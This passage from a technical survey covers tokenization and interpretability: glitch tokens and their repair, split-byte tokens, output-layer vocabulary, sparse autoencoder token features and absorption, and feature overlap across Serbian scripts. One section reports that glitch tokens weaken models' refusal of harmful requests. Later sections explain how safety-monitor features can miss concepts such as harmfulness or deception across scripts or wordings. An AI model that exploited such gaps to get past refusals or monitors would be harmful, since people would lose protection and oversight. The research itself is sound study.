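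How a glitch token is split also affects whether splitting repairs it. Undoing the last merge for each glitch token, without changing any other word, repaired only 38% to 44% of them in three models. Splitting the tokens into single characters or bytes repaired at most 54%.

The models' predictions of the text after a glitch token are better evidence that the repair restores meaning. Tang and colleagues measured prediction loss on the next 32 tokens, which were the same before and after the repair, and found that it fell by 3.8% on average. In another test, five models answered questions about things whose names contained glitch tokens, and the share of relevant answers rose from 43.7% to 69.3%.

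An interpretability probe for the icon library might also find nothing at the single token "fortawesome", because the model hasn't represented the library there, but could work at the last piece of a replacement sequence. Tang and colleagues measured only behavior, so this remains to be tested.

Glitch tokens have little effect in everyday use. Only 1.9% of the questions in four standard benchmarks contained one. GlitchPatch replaced a token in 489 cases across the ten models, which corrected five answers and made two wrong.

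### Tokens that contain part of a character

Well-trained tokens can also cause errors. Llama 3.1's vocabulary has 1,224 tokens that contain only some of a character's bytes. *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when two of these tokens form an unusual pair.

One of their phrases is サーミ能, which mixes Japanese katakana with a Chinese character. The third character, ミ, has three bytes: E3, 83 and 9F. The tokenizer puts サー and the first two bytes in one token, and the third byte and 能 in the next, so neither token can be decoded by itself.

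Jang and colleagues built up to 100 such phrases for each of five models. To rule out under-training, they used only tokens from the better-trained half of the vocabulary, according to Land and Bartolo's measures. They counted a phrase as a failure only if the model couldn't repeat it in response to any of four prompts. For comparison, they tested pairs of complete tokens with similar amounts of training. They also split the original phrases at character boundaries and encoded each part separately, so that ミ stayed whole.

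| Model | Pairs of complete tokens | Phrases with a split character | Same phrases, character kept whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0% | 33% | 12% |
| Mistral Nemo | 1% | 73% | 1% |
| EXAONE 3.0 7.8B | 20% | 77% | 50% |
| Command R | 8% | 49% | 55% |

For Llama 3.1, tokenizing the same text so that the character stayed whole reduced failures by about 90%, even though this segmentation is non-canonical and has more tokens to reproduce.

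Jang and colleagues suggest that models learn these tokens only in a narrow range of contexts. A token that ends in E3 83 must be followed by one that completes the character, and the possible characters may have nothing in common. The model therefore relies heavily on the neighbouring token and does badly when it is unfamiliar. This explanation fits four of the models but not Command R, which did slightly worse with the character kept whole, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

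The phrases are artificial, and most combine scripts that rarely appear together, so the failure rates are weak evidence about ordinary Japanese or Chinese text. But searching for under-trained embeddings will miss some faulty inputs, because each token in these phrases seems well trained and only the combination fails. Developers could avoid the problem by preventing BPE from merging bytes across character boundaries.

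### Unwanted vocabulary in the output layer

A model might also have learned some vocabulary too well. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, looked for such vocabulary in the output layer, the matrix W that turns a model's final vector into a score for every token. The method uses singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into directions ordered by strength:

W = U S Vᵀ

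Each column of U gives every token a score for one direction. Miyashita listed the 20 highest-scoring tokens for each of the 30 strongest directions. This method requires no prompts and only a few lines of code.

In Qwen2.5 1.5B, several of these lists contained words that Miyashita considered too offensive to publish. These words appeared in both the base model and the chat version. Miyashita concludes that they were over-represented in the training data, the opposite of glitch tokens, and that later safety training didn't remove them.

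The first conclusion is doubtful. Miyashita had no access to the training data and inferred the words' frequency from their prominence in the matrix. The same reasoning leads to the claim that Gemma 2 2B saw a lot of old printed text, because its strongest direction is full of words with the long s (ſ), as in "itſelf". But Land and Bartolo found that many tokens with this letter were under-trained in the first Gemma models. Since the embeddings of unused tokens drift in a shared direction, the model may have learned never to output a prominent group of tokens. The sign of each direction is also arbitrary, so a high score doesn't by itself mean the model is more likely to output a token.

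The fact that the words survived safety training is also only weak evidence of a safety problem. Gemma's output layer hardly changed between the base and chat versions, so chat training must have worked mainly outside that layer. A model needs offensive words in its vocabulary to recognise them, and it can learn when not to use them in other parts of the model.

Miyashita also used the decomposition to look for glitch tokens by finding vocabulary entries with unusually low total scores across all directions. In GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, 4.88% of the vocabulary fell below the cutoff, including many strings from Chinese gambling spam. These strings were probably common in the tokenizer's training data but rare in the model's. The cutoff is a rule of thumb, and Miyashita hasn't checked it against known glitch tokens.

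### Do glitch tokens weaken refusal?

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* that glitch tokens can make models produce unsafe output. After they edited the embeddings of these tokens, the average rate of unsafe output in their tests fell from 96.36% to 2.87%.

The GlitchPatch study repeated the test with randomly chosen glitch tokens and found a much smaller effect. Tang and colleagues gave three models 1,000 harmful requests each, with a glitch token in every request. Another language model judged the answers and agreed with human reviewers 93% of the time on a sample of 100.

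| Model | Unsafe answers, original tokens | Unsafe answers, after GlitchPatch |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 30.9% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 22.1% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.3% | 4.1% |
| Average | 23.4% | 6.1% |

The text of each request was the same in both columns, so the change in tokens caused the reduction. But the study doesn't report results for the same requests without the glitch string. It therefore can't show how much unsafe output the glitch tokens added, or whether the remaining 6.1% is related to them.

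The unsafe answers suggest that the models still understood much of the requests but refused less often, because a model that had completely lost track of a request would be more likely to write something irrelevant than something harmful. The models may have missed that a request was harmful, or recognised the harm and answered anyway. The judge's score doesn't distinguish these cases or measure whether an unsafe answer was useful for the request.

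A comparison with two other repair methods suggests that refusal doesn't depend only on how well a model processes the token. GlitchCleaner, which adds a small trained component to the model, repaired about 73% of glitch tokens in these three models and left 15.6% of answers unsafe. GlitchEdit, the embedding method from the earlier study, repaired only about 60% of the tokens but left 8.8% of answers unsafe. If unsafe answers came only from failures to repeat, spell or count the token, GlitchCleaner should have left fewer of them.

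A further test could put the same tokens in harmless requests, which would show how much comprehension the models lose. Another could put ordinary nonsense strings in the harmful requests, which would show whether any odd text has the same effect. The second test is especially important because the earlier study found that the effect carries over to models with different tokenizers. Such a model may split the string into well-trained pieces, and then an under-trained embedding can't be the cause.

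## Sparse autoencoder features that track tokens

Many features in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) represent little more than the token at the current position. Such a feature can fail to activate when a text expresses the token's meaning in other words.

### Why common tokens fill the dictionary

SAE training minimises the average reconstruction error over many token positions, so whatever appears most often has the most influence. Suppose " the" appears 50,000 times in a million tokens, and a feature for it removes one unit of error each time, or 50,000 units in total. A feature for an idea that appears 20 times in the same text removes only 200 units in total, even if it removes ten each time. These numbers are invented, but real text is at least as uneven. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, found that many short token sequences in web text were more than a million times as common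 as an arbitrary one.

Researchers who examined a public set of SAEs for the smallest GPT-2 model estimated that 35% to 45% of the features reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70% reconstruct common token pairs, with some features in both groups. They also inspected the first 21 features in one layer by hand and judged more than half of them uninteresting. Some fired on a single token such as "told", "With" or "Pier", and others on a small set such as "weeks", "months" and "years".

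Deeper layers keep much of the token's identity, so token frequency still matters there. Dooms and Wilhelm compared the vector at the end of a prompt with the vectors the model produces for each vocabulary entry on its own. More than 20% of the time, the closest match was the prompt's actual last token or a near-copy that differed only in spaces or capitals. This was true in every layer and model they tested, including a Gemma model with a vocabulary of 256,000 entries.

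A larger dictionary doesn't solve the problem. In small SAEs, one feature has to cover many tokens, but as the dictionary grows, features become specific to one token or a few. The SAEs also reconstruct common tokens more accurately than rare ones, so an SAE may represent a rare word badly even if the model handles it well.

### Giving tokens their own table

Dooms and Wilhelm's remedy is to store the token's contribution outside the dictionary. They add a lookup table with one learned vector for every vocabulary entry:

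x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec + W_lookup(t)

Here t is the token at the current position. Each vector in the table starts as the model's activation for that token without any context, and training adjusts it. The features f only have to represent how the actual activation differs from the token's vector. The encoder doesn't use the table, so researchers can compute the features as before.

In GPT-2, SAEs with the table needed about 25% fewer active features than ordinary SAEs for the same reconstruction quality, and in training they reached the ordinary SAEs' final quality 6 to 10 times faster. Fewer than 5% of their features responded strongly to any single token.

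The table also helped in Pythia 1.4B, a somewhat larger model. The comparison used top-k SAEs, which keep only the k most active features at each position instead of penalising activity. The figures show how much the model's prediction loss rose when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the real activations:

| Layer | Top-k SAE | Top-k SAE with token table |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.6% | 4.5% |
| 16 | 8.1% | 5.5% |
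| 20 | 15.5% | 12.1% |

The remaining features may be more meaningful, but this is less certain. The researchers rated features from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning) without knowing which SAE each came from. The average rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for top-k SAEs on GPT-2, but the researchers rated only 20 features per SAE and advise caution. The Pythia SAEs had also trained on only 70 million tokens, which was too few, and both language models are tiny by current standards.

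The table probably works less well for words that the tokenizer splits. If "lowest" becomes "low" + "est", the table supplies the vector for "est" at the last position, but the early layers have already built a representation of the whole word there. The ordinary features then have to reconstruct the difference between the two. Dooms and Wilhelm suggest extending the table to longer token sequences, which would cover common split words.

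### Feature absorption

An SAE can also hide a general concept inside a token's feature. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this problem feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* and demonstrated it with a spelling task, which makes a good test because the right answer is always known. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and then a new word. They trained a probe for each first letter on the residual-stream vector at the word's token and looked for SAE features that detected the same letter.

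In layer 3, one feature seemed to stand for "starts with S". It fired on most words beginning with that letter and had an F1 score of 0.81. But it did not fire on " short", even though a probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. Another feature, which fires on variants such as "short" and "SHORT", was active instead.

Chanin and colleagues then switched off features one at a time to see which ones the model's answer depended on. For " short", switching off the word's own feature had by far the largest effect. After they removed the part of that feature pointing in the S probe's direction, switching off the rest no longer had a significant effect. So the "short" feature carried the information about the letter.

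The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for everything else about the word "short". Assume that both have length 1 and are at right angles, so that the vector for " short" is s + w. An SAE can reconstruct this vector perfectly in two ways:

| Solution | Active features | Activations | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features for s and w | 2 | 1 and 1 | 2λ |
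| One feature pointing along s + w | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 1.41λ |

The second solution has a lower sparsity penalty, so training favours it. The "starts with S" feature must then not activate on " short", or the reconstruction would include s twice. Training a top-k SAE favours the second solution for a similar reason, because it leaves one more feature available to represent something else.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data whose true features they knew. When four features occurred independently, an SAE recovered all of them. When a specific feature occurred only together with a more general one, the SAE merged the general feature into its latent for the specific one, and the latent for the general feature failed to fire when both were present.

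To measure absorption in real models, they looked for words that the probe classified correctly but on which all the main features for the letter were silent. They counted a case as absorption only if a single other feature pointed partly in the probe's direction and clearly had the largest effect on the answer:

absorption rate = absorbed words / words the probe classified correctly

This misses cases where the general feature fires weakly or several features share its role, so the true rate is probably higher. Even so, absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones. Wider dictionaries and stricter sparsity made it worse.

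Absorption would be a serious problem for safety monitoring. A feature that seems to detect harmful requests might fail to activate on requests containing a particular word, because that word's feature represents the harmfulness instead. But Chanin and colleagues tested only first letters, which are an extreme case, since " short" starts with S in every sentence. Few words are harmful in every context, so training should favor merging harmfulness into a word's feature less strongly.

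### Newer designs

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 SAEs of seven types, using a version of the absorption test that also detects partial absorption. Matryoshka SAEs did best. Their dictionaries are nested, so a first group of features has to reconstruct the activation alone, then together with a second group, and so on. This discourages absorption because a general feature in the first group can't rely on a more specific feature in a later group. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, absorption worsened only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs but clearly in all other types. However, Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct activations less accurately than the best alternatives.

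Two designs from 2026 are meant to build the structure of concepts into the SAE. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) arranges features in a tree and allows a specific feature to fire only if its more general parent does. If "short" were a child of "starts with S", the parent would have to fire whenever "short" did. On GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs and reconstructed activations better, but many of their features never fired.

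The tree can also link unrelated features. In one case, a parent feature for words about time, such as "today" and "morning", had a child that fired on "Republican" and "Democrat". The parent was weakly active on the child's words, which was enough to satisfy the rule.

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from a different explanation. Some concepts need more than one direction. In Mistral 7B, for example, the months form a ring in calendar order, and an SAE whose features are single directions has to cut the ring into pieces. Their design, SASA, switches on groups of six directions at a time, so one group can hold the whole ring. They compared it with three standard types of SAE on GPT-2 small:

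| Measure | SASA | Best standard SAE |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption, complete cases only | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Absorption in families such as months, colors and animals | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy at telling which family member is present | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Model performance kept after reconstruction | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Automatic interpretability score | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The second row suggests that absorption affects meaning as well as spelling. However, that test favours SASA because it scored a group of six directions for SASA but single features for the others. The first-letter test is the fairer comparison because it scored single directions for every SAE.

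The rankings also vary between studies. In GPT-2 small, Dalili and Mahdavi found less first-letter absorption in an ordinary SAE than in a Matryoshka SAE, the reverse of what Karvonen and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B. Model size could be one reason. Karvonen and colleagues saw quite different patterns in a small Pythia model and suspect that small models represent concepts such as spelling only weakly. But Cao and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs beat top-k ones at a different layer of GPT-2 small. Dalili and Mahdavi did get a similar improvement in a larger model, Mistral 7B, where complete absorption fell from 17.0% to 4.4%, although they compared against an older SAE that other researchers had trained.

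### Features for whole passages

All the SAEs so far reconstruct one token position at a time. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, instead average the vectors over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens and describe the average with a single set of features. They trained three versions on Qwen3.5-9B, with different targets:

| Version | Input | What it has to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-Chunk | Average of chunk A | The same average |
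| Cross-Chunk | Average of chunk A | The average of a neighbouring chunk B |
| Joint-Chunk | Average of chunk A | Both, with weights of 80% and 20% |

The model processes the two chunks separately, so the vectors for A contain no information copied from B. Cross-Chunk therefore has to predict B from what the chunks have in common, which is more likely to be their subject than their exact wording. Mean-Chunk does not have to do this and can still use features for words that are frequent in the chunk.

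Wang and colleagues compared these versions with two token-level SAEs trained on the same billion tokens, BatchTopK and Temporal. BatchTopK limits the average number of active features across a batch. Temporal also encourages neighbouring tokens to share features. The researchers drew 1,000 features at random from each dictionary and, for each feature, showed a language model ten passages that strongly activated it. A feature counted as high-level if one idea explained at least six of the passages and no surface pattern, such as a fixed phrase, was enough to explain them. By this test, 34.8% of Mean-Chunk's features were high-level, about twice BatchTopK's 17.2%.

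They also tested whether features detect backtracking, where someone gives up a plan and tries another. A feature that fires on "wait" would miss a story about travellers who find a bridge closed and take the ferry instead, and it could wrongly fire on "please wait by the door". For each SAE, the researchers chose one backtracking feature using 400 passages written by a language model. They then had the model rewrite 100 others to keep the change of plan but remove the typical cue words. Mean-Chunk's feature detected 66% of the rewritten passages, while the features from the two token-level SAEs detected less than 5%.

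This gap exaggerates the difference because the rewriting also removed the words that the token-level features had fired on, so those features were almost bound to fail. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that a search for unusual examples of reasoning would face the same difficulty. Temporal had the highest detection rate on the original passages across all five kinds of reasoning they tested. The scoring method also matters. When they averaged BatchTopK's features over chunks and reset the threshold, BatchTopK detected 31 percentage points fewer of the original backtracking passages but correctly rejected 24 points more of the passages that had only the cue words.

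A retrieval test gives better evidence that chunk features depend less on wording, because it didn't target the words that activated any particular SAE. The task was to match a passage to another from the same document that shared at most a tenth of its words, out of 749 candidates. Cross-Chunk ranked the right passage in its top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for Temporal.

Chunk-level SAEs produce one set of features for up to 512 tokens, which limits interpretability because the features can't show which word a concept came from. The tokenizer also still affects the features, since a word split into five tokens contributes five vectors to the average instead of the one it would contribute as a single token.

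### Are token features a flaw?

One reply to these criticisms is that token features accurately describe the model. A language model has to represent the token it is processing, and its activations stay close to that token's vector even in deep layers, so an SAE that left this out would describe the model badly. Some features for pairs of tokens may also represent words that the tokenizer splits, in which case they show the result of detokenization.

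The experiment on " short" supports part of this reply, because the model's answer depended on the word's feature. But the answer depended on the part of that feature that pointed in the general S direction, which the probe had found across many words. The model apparently uses a shared representation of the letter, which the SAE included in the feature for a single word. The artificial data also support this reading, since the SAE merged true features that were separate. A token feature can therefore reconstruct an activation accurately and still misrepresent how the model organises its concepts.

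How much this matters depends on the purpose. A researcher tracing how a model completes a sentence needs token information, because the explanation would fail without it. Someone searching for unexpected concepts gains little from a feature that fires on the token " told", because the token is already visible in the input. The lookup table suits both, since it keeps token information without letting it fill the dictionary. A safety monitor mainly needs a feature that fires every time the concept appears.

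### Do features fire on similar text?

Reading the passages that activate a feature can't show which relevant passages fail to activate it. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tested for these failures by giving a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, asking it to write ten similar ones, and checking how many of those activated the feature. The test didn't use a written description of the feature, so an inaccurate automatic label couldn't affect the score.

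In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. It was also lower in larger SAEs for all seven SAE types in the SAEBench collection, including Matryoshka. In one large SAE, 1,347 features had interpretability scores of at least 0.9, but 82 of these fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth.

The failures don't seem to come from flaws in the new passages. Human reviewers compared 62 of the passages that had failed to activate a feature with passages that did activate it, and rated 79% of the 62 indistinguishable. For real activating passages, the figure was 83%.

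The averages may still be too high, because the test excluded rare features and those that need a long context. These exclusions removed 79% of the features in the largest SAEs. More importantly for tokenization, a feature that tracks only a token could get a perfect score. If a feature fires on " watermelon", the language model will write new sentences about watermelons, and nearly all will contain the same token. High sensitivity in this test therefore doesn't show that a feature would fire on the word when it is spelled or segmented differently.

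A direct test would retokenize the same text and keep the SAE's weights fixed, but none of the papers discussed here reports one. The evidence on detokenization shows that models need more layers to rebuild words split into more pieces, so the "short" feature in layer 3 might still fire at the end of a two-piece split but probably not at the end of a four-piece one. The general "starts with S" feature might fire on the first piece, " sh", even though it did not fire on the whole word.

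If the feature didn't fire, there would be two possible explanations. The model may have failed to rebuild the word, as happens in Llama 2 with advance + d, or it may have rebuilt the word in a form that the SAE's encoder doesn't detect. Comparing the vector at the last piece with the vector for the intact word would help tell these apart. If the two vectors are nearly the same and the feature doesn't fire, the blind spot is in the SAE.

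## One language in two scripts: Serbian

Serbian speakers write one language in two alphabets. "Град градила", the phrase that Qwen3's tokenizer splits into five pieces, becomes "Grad gradila" in Latin letters, with the same words, grammar and meaning. Each Cyrillic letter has a fixed Latin equivalent, so a short program can convert any text. (The reverse has rare exceptions, because the Latin pair "nj" usually stands for one Cyrillic letter but occasionally for two.)

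The Cyrillic and Latin versions of a Serbian text share no tokens except digits and punctuation. Mostly the same sparse autoencoder (SAE) features should be active for both versions if the features represent meaning, but few should be if they mainly track tokens, as many do.

Unlike retokenization, changing the alphabet also changes the characters, and one alphabet may be more common in the training data. So if features don't carry over from one alphabet to the other, the tokenizer isn't necessarily the cause.

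### Counting shared features

The usual measure of how far two sets A and B agree is the Jaccard overlap, the number of items in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose the Latin version of a sentence activates features 3, 8, 12, 20 and 41, and the Cyrillic version activates 3, 8, 12, 20 and 57. The versions share four of six distinct features, so the overlap J is 4/6, or about 0.67. The share of each version's features that also appear in the other is higher, at four out of five. For two sets of equal size, that share is 2J/(1 + J).

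Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, put together 30 short sentences, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, in English and both Serbian scripts. The study covered five of Google's Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. For three or four layers of each model, Karne recorded which of an SAE's 65,536 features were active at the last token of each sentence. Averaged over all models and layers, the overlaps were:

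| Pair of sentences | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Same sentence, two Serbian scripts | 0.58 |
| Original and paraphrase, same Serbian script | 0.54 |
| Original in one script, paraphrase in the other | 0.47 |
| Unrelated sentences, two Serbian scripts | 0.28 |
| Unrelated sentences, Serbian and English | 0.19 |

The third row controls for memorization. A model could have learned to link the two versions of a text it saw in both scripts, but it is unlikely to have seen a sentence in one script and its paraphrase in the other.

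Script matters less in larger models. In the smallest model, the same sentence in two scripts had a feature overlap of 0.50, barely more than the 0.42 for unrelated sentences. In the largest, the figures were 0.65 and 0.21. Karne concludes that changing the script disturbs the features less than paraphrasing does, but this is true only of the three larger models. In the model with one billion parameters, the two changes had about the same effect, and in the one with 270 million, changing the script had a larger effect than paraphrasing.

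### Separating script, wording, language and meaning

Karne's follow-up, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), uses 300 sentences from news, textbooks and travel guides and adds Russian, a related language written in Cyrillic. Native speakers checked the paraphrases and corrected 29% of the Serbian ones. The main results cover all 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B and use SAEs with 16,384 features. The last column below converts each average overlap into the rough share of features that survive, assuming the sets are the same size. The average overlap for wording is 0.66 in the paper's first version and 0.63 in the revised version.

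| What differs | Texts compared | Overlap | Features that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian Latin and Serbian Cyrillic | 0.73 | 84% |
| Wording | English original and English paraphrase | 0.63–0.66 | 77–80% |
| Language and wording | Serbian Cyrillic and Russian | 0.50 | 67% |
| Script, language and wording | English original and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 56% |
| All of these and meaning | English original and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | 23% |

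The fourth row is the best evidence that some features represent meaning, because its two texts have almost nothing else in common. Their feature overlap peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. The overlap between the two Serbian scripts stayed high through most of the network and dropped sharply near the output.

The exact numbers depend on the model and the SAE. In Llama 3.1 8B, with SAEs from a different project, the average overlap between the scripts was only 0.48. Karne reports that changing the script still had the smallest effect, but the overlap when the wording changed was between 0.4 and 0.6 throughout, so the difference can't have been large.

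Both studies measure features only at the last token, so their figures describe the information the model has accumulated by the end of a sentence, not which features are active at a word such as "grad" or "град". Nearly all the sentences Karne prints end in a full stop, which is the same token in every script, so a feature that tracks the full stop would count as shared. This probably adds little to the overlap, since the unrelated English and Russian sentences also end in full stops and their overlap is only 0.13.

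### Do labels hold in Serbian?

An SAE has so many features that researchers usually have a language model give each one a short label, such as "airport". Neuronpedia, a public website, collects these labels, which can be doubtful even for simple features. One GPT-2 feature on the site has two automatic labels, "Russian words written in a Cyrillic script" and "Cyrillic characters primarily used in the Serbian language". The tokens it makes more likely include к, л, и, н and м, which Russian and Serbian both use.

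If a label names a topic, the feature should be active whenever a text is about that topic, in any language. Karne tested this at four layers of Gemma 3 27B:

1. For each sentence, find the features that are active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase. These probably track content.
2. Have a language model read their labels and discard those that describe spelling, particular tokens or a language. This removed a third of the labels.
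3. Check whether the remaining features are also active on the English paraphrase, the Russian original and the two Serbian versions. Each failure counts as a miss.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic | Cyrillic / Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
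| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

At layer 53, the features missed the Serbian versions 30.1% of the time on average, about four times the English rate. They also missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.23 to 1.48. At layer 16, the two scripts did not measurably differ. The gap between scripts also widened with depth in the 1- and 12-billion-parameter models, and in the 27-billion-parameter model the features missed Cyrillic more often in every group of topics.

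For example, a feature labeled "airport" was active on the English, Russian and Latin Serbian versions of a sentence about Timbuktu that mentions its airport, but not on the Cyrillic Serbian version. Some features failed on the Latin version instead. One labeled "diseases and conditions" was active on the Cyrillic version of a sentence about infectious diseases but not on the Latin one.

The features themselves respond differently to the two scripts, and their labels don't indicate this. The gap between the scripts was about the same when Karne used a different labeling model or skipped the label filter, so the labels didn't cause it.

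The factor of four probably overstates how much worse these features are in Serbian. Karne picked features that were active on an English and a Russian version of the sentence, then tested them on another version in each language. The selection didn't use Serbian, so the features were bound to do worse on it. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts is fairer, because the selection used one language in each alphabet.

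Some misses are also weak evidence about Serbian. Karne checked 60 of them by hand. The label at least partly fitted the feature's strongest examples in 92% of cases, but the labeled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. For instance, a feature labeled "emergency preparedness" was counted as missing a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. In such cases, the label didn't explain why the feature was active even in English and Russian.

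This test also read only the last token, whereas a safety monitor would normally check every token. The "airport" feature may have been active at the Serbian word for airport but not at the final full stop. Karne points out that a more general feature may also have been active in place of the one that failed. That would resemble feature absorption in reverse.

### How good overlap produces missed features

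Features overlap well between the two scripts, but an overlap of 0.73 still leaves plenty of room for misses. At layer 31, a text activates about 22 features on average. If two versions each activate 22 and their overlap is 0.73, they share about 19, so three or four of the features active in one script are inactive in the other. That overlap is fairly good evidence that the model treats the two versions alike, but someone who relies on one particular feature has roughly a one-in-six chance of losing it.

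The miss rates in the label test are higher than one in six partly because the test compares Serbian with English and Russian, not with Serbian in the other script. The average overlap also doesn't show the drop near the output, where the label test found its largest gap.

A monitor could combine several features for the same concept. If two features each missed 35% of Cyrillic sentences independently, together they would miss only about 12%. But features for one concept may well fail on the same sentences, and Karne doesn't report how often that happens. The study didn't test any safety monitor, and its example of a "deception" feature that weakens in Serbian Cyrillic is hypothetical.

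### Training data or tokens?

Karne attributes the misses to training data. A feature works best on the forms of a concept that the model has seen most, and Serbian Cyrillic is rare on the web. The argument rests on the order of the miss rates, but the number of tokens per word gives the same order:

| Form | Average miss rate | Estimated share of web pages | Tokens per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10.1% | 40–45% | 1.24 |
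| Russian | 15.3% | 6–7% | 1.88 |
| Serbian Latin | 22.2% | 0.14–0.19% | 1.98 |
| Serbian Cyrillic | 26.1% | 0.06–0.08% | 2.26 |

The web shares for the two Serbian scripts are rough figures that combine Serbian's total share, 0.2% to 0.27% of pages, with a 2016 estimate that about 70% of Serbian usage is in Latin script. The 30-sentence study assumed that the two scripts were about equally common.

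To test whether tokenization affected the overlap between each sentence's two versions, Karne counted how many more tokens the Cyrillic version had than the Latin one, 5.4 on average. Sentences with more extra tokens had slightly less overlap (r = −0.17), but the difference in tokens explained only 3% of the variation in overlap. In Karne's 30-sentence study, the correlation was 0.055 and not statistically significant.

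This isn't enough evidence to rule out the tokenizer as a cause. The correlation uses overlap averaged over all layers, but the gap in miss rates appears only in the deeper ones, and Karne didn't compare token counts with miss rates. Token count is also a crude measure of segmentation. Llama 2, for example, reconstructs "shown" from one two-token split but not from another. Finally, every word has different tokens in the two scripts, so the data include no pairs with the same tokens to serve as a reference.

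The lack of a gap at layer 16 is better evidence for Karne's view. Models assemble most split words in their first few layers. If the tokenizer had stopped the model from recognising Cyrillic words, the features should already have missed them more often at layer 16.

The gap may grow with depth because later layers prepare the model's output. *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) studied Hindi and Arabic sentences in their native scripts and in Latin letters. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe could hardly tell the scripts apart in the early layers but did so almost perfectly in the later ones, where the model must choose a script for its next token. Copying the activity of just five attention heads from a run on native-script Hindi made the model answer a Latin-script prompt in Devanagari. If Gemma prepares its output in a similar way, late-layer features for content could weaken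 because the vector increasingly represents the next token. The choice of vocabulary would then still contribute to the gap, but through the model's output.

Training data and tokenization are also hard to separate in principle, because the training data shapes the tokenizer. In *Beyond Two Bytes per Letter*, Dobrovolskyi (2026) used OpenAI's o200k tokenizer to encode word lists from five languages in both Latin and Cyrillic. In every language, the script more common online needed fewer tokens. That was Latin for Serbian, Azerbaijani and Moldovan, and Cyrillic for Ukrainian and Kazakh.

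Dobrovolskyi then trained new BPE tokenizers with 100,000 entries on different mixtures of English and Ukrainian:

| Ukrainian share of training text | Tokens per Ukrainian word | Tokens per English word |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.89 | 1.51 |
| 10% | 2.37 | 1.53 |
| 50% | 2.11 | 1.60 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.34 |

So Cyrillic's two bytes per letter don't force a high token count. If Serbian Cyrillic is rare, the tokenizer learns fewer merges for it and the model sees fewer examples of it, and either could weaken a feature. Karne's two explanations overlap, because a token count partly measures how common a script was in the tokenizer's training text. To separate them, one could split Latin Serbian into as many tokens as the Cyrillic version and rerun the label test with the same model and SAE. If the misses rose to the Cyrillic level, segmentation would be enough to explain the gap.

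### Features for one language or one script

Some features respond to the language of a text and not to its content. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, searched for them by measuring how often each feature is active in each of 15 languages. They scaled these rates to add up to 1 and computed their entropy:

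H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the scaled rate for language k. A feature active in only one language has an entropy of 0, and one equally active in all 15 has an entropy of ln 15, about 2.7. The researchers kept low-entropy features that were active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of examples in one language, and less than half as often in any other language.

In Llama 3.2 1B, 540 of about two million features passed, mostly in the middle and late layers. Features shared by nine or more languages were concentrated in the early and middle layers. This fits the drop in overlap between the Serbian scripts near the output.

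Automatic labels describe these features only moderately well. When a language model used the labels to predict which new examples would activate a feature, 85% of its positive predictions were right, but it found only 64% of the activating examples. Two English-specific features in the last layer have long labels that describe dialogue, dates and proper nouns but never mention English, so a researcher who read only the labels would not know that these features are largely inactive in other languages.

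*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to sentences in nine languages with non-Latin scripts, including Hindi, Russian and Chinese, and to automatic Latin transcriptions of the same sentences. The overlap between the features selected for the native and Latin versions was mostly below 0.3. The Latin versions shared almost no selected features with English. Just removing the accents from romanized Hindi produced a largely different set. But shuffling the words left most of the selection intact in many languages, so these features seem to depend more on characters and tokens than on grammar.

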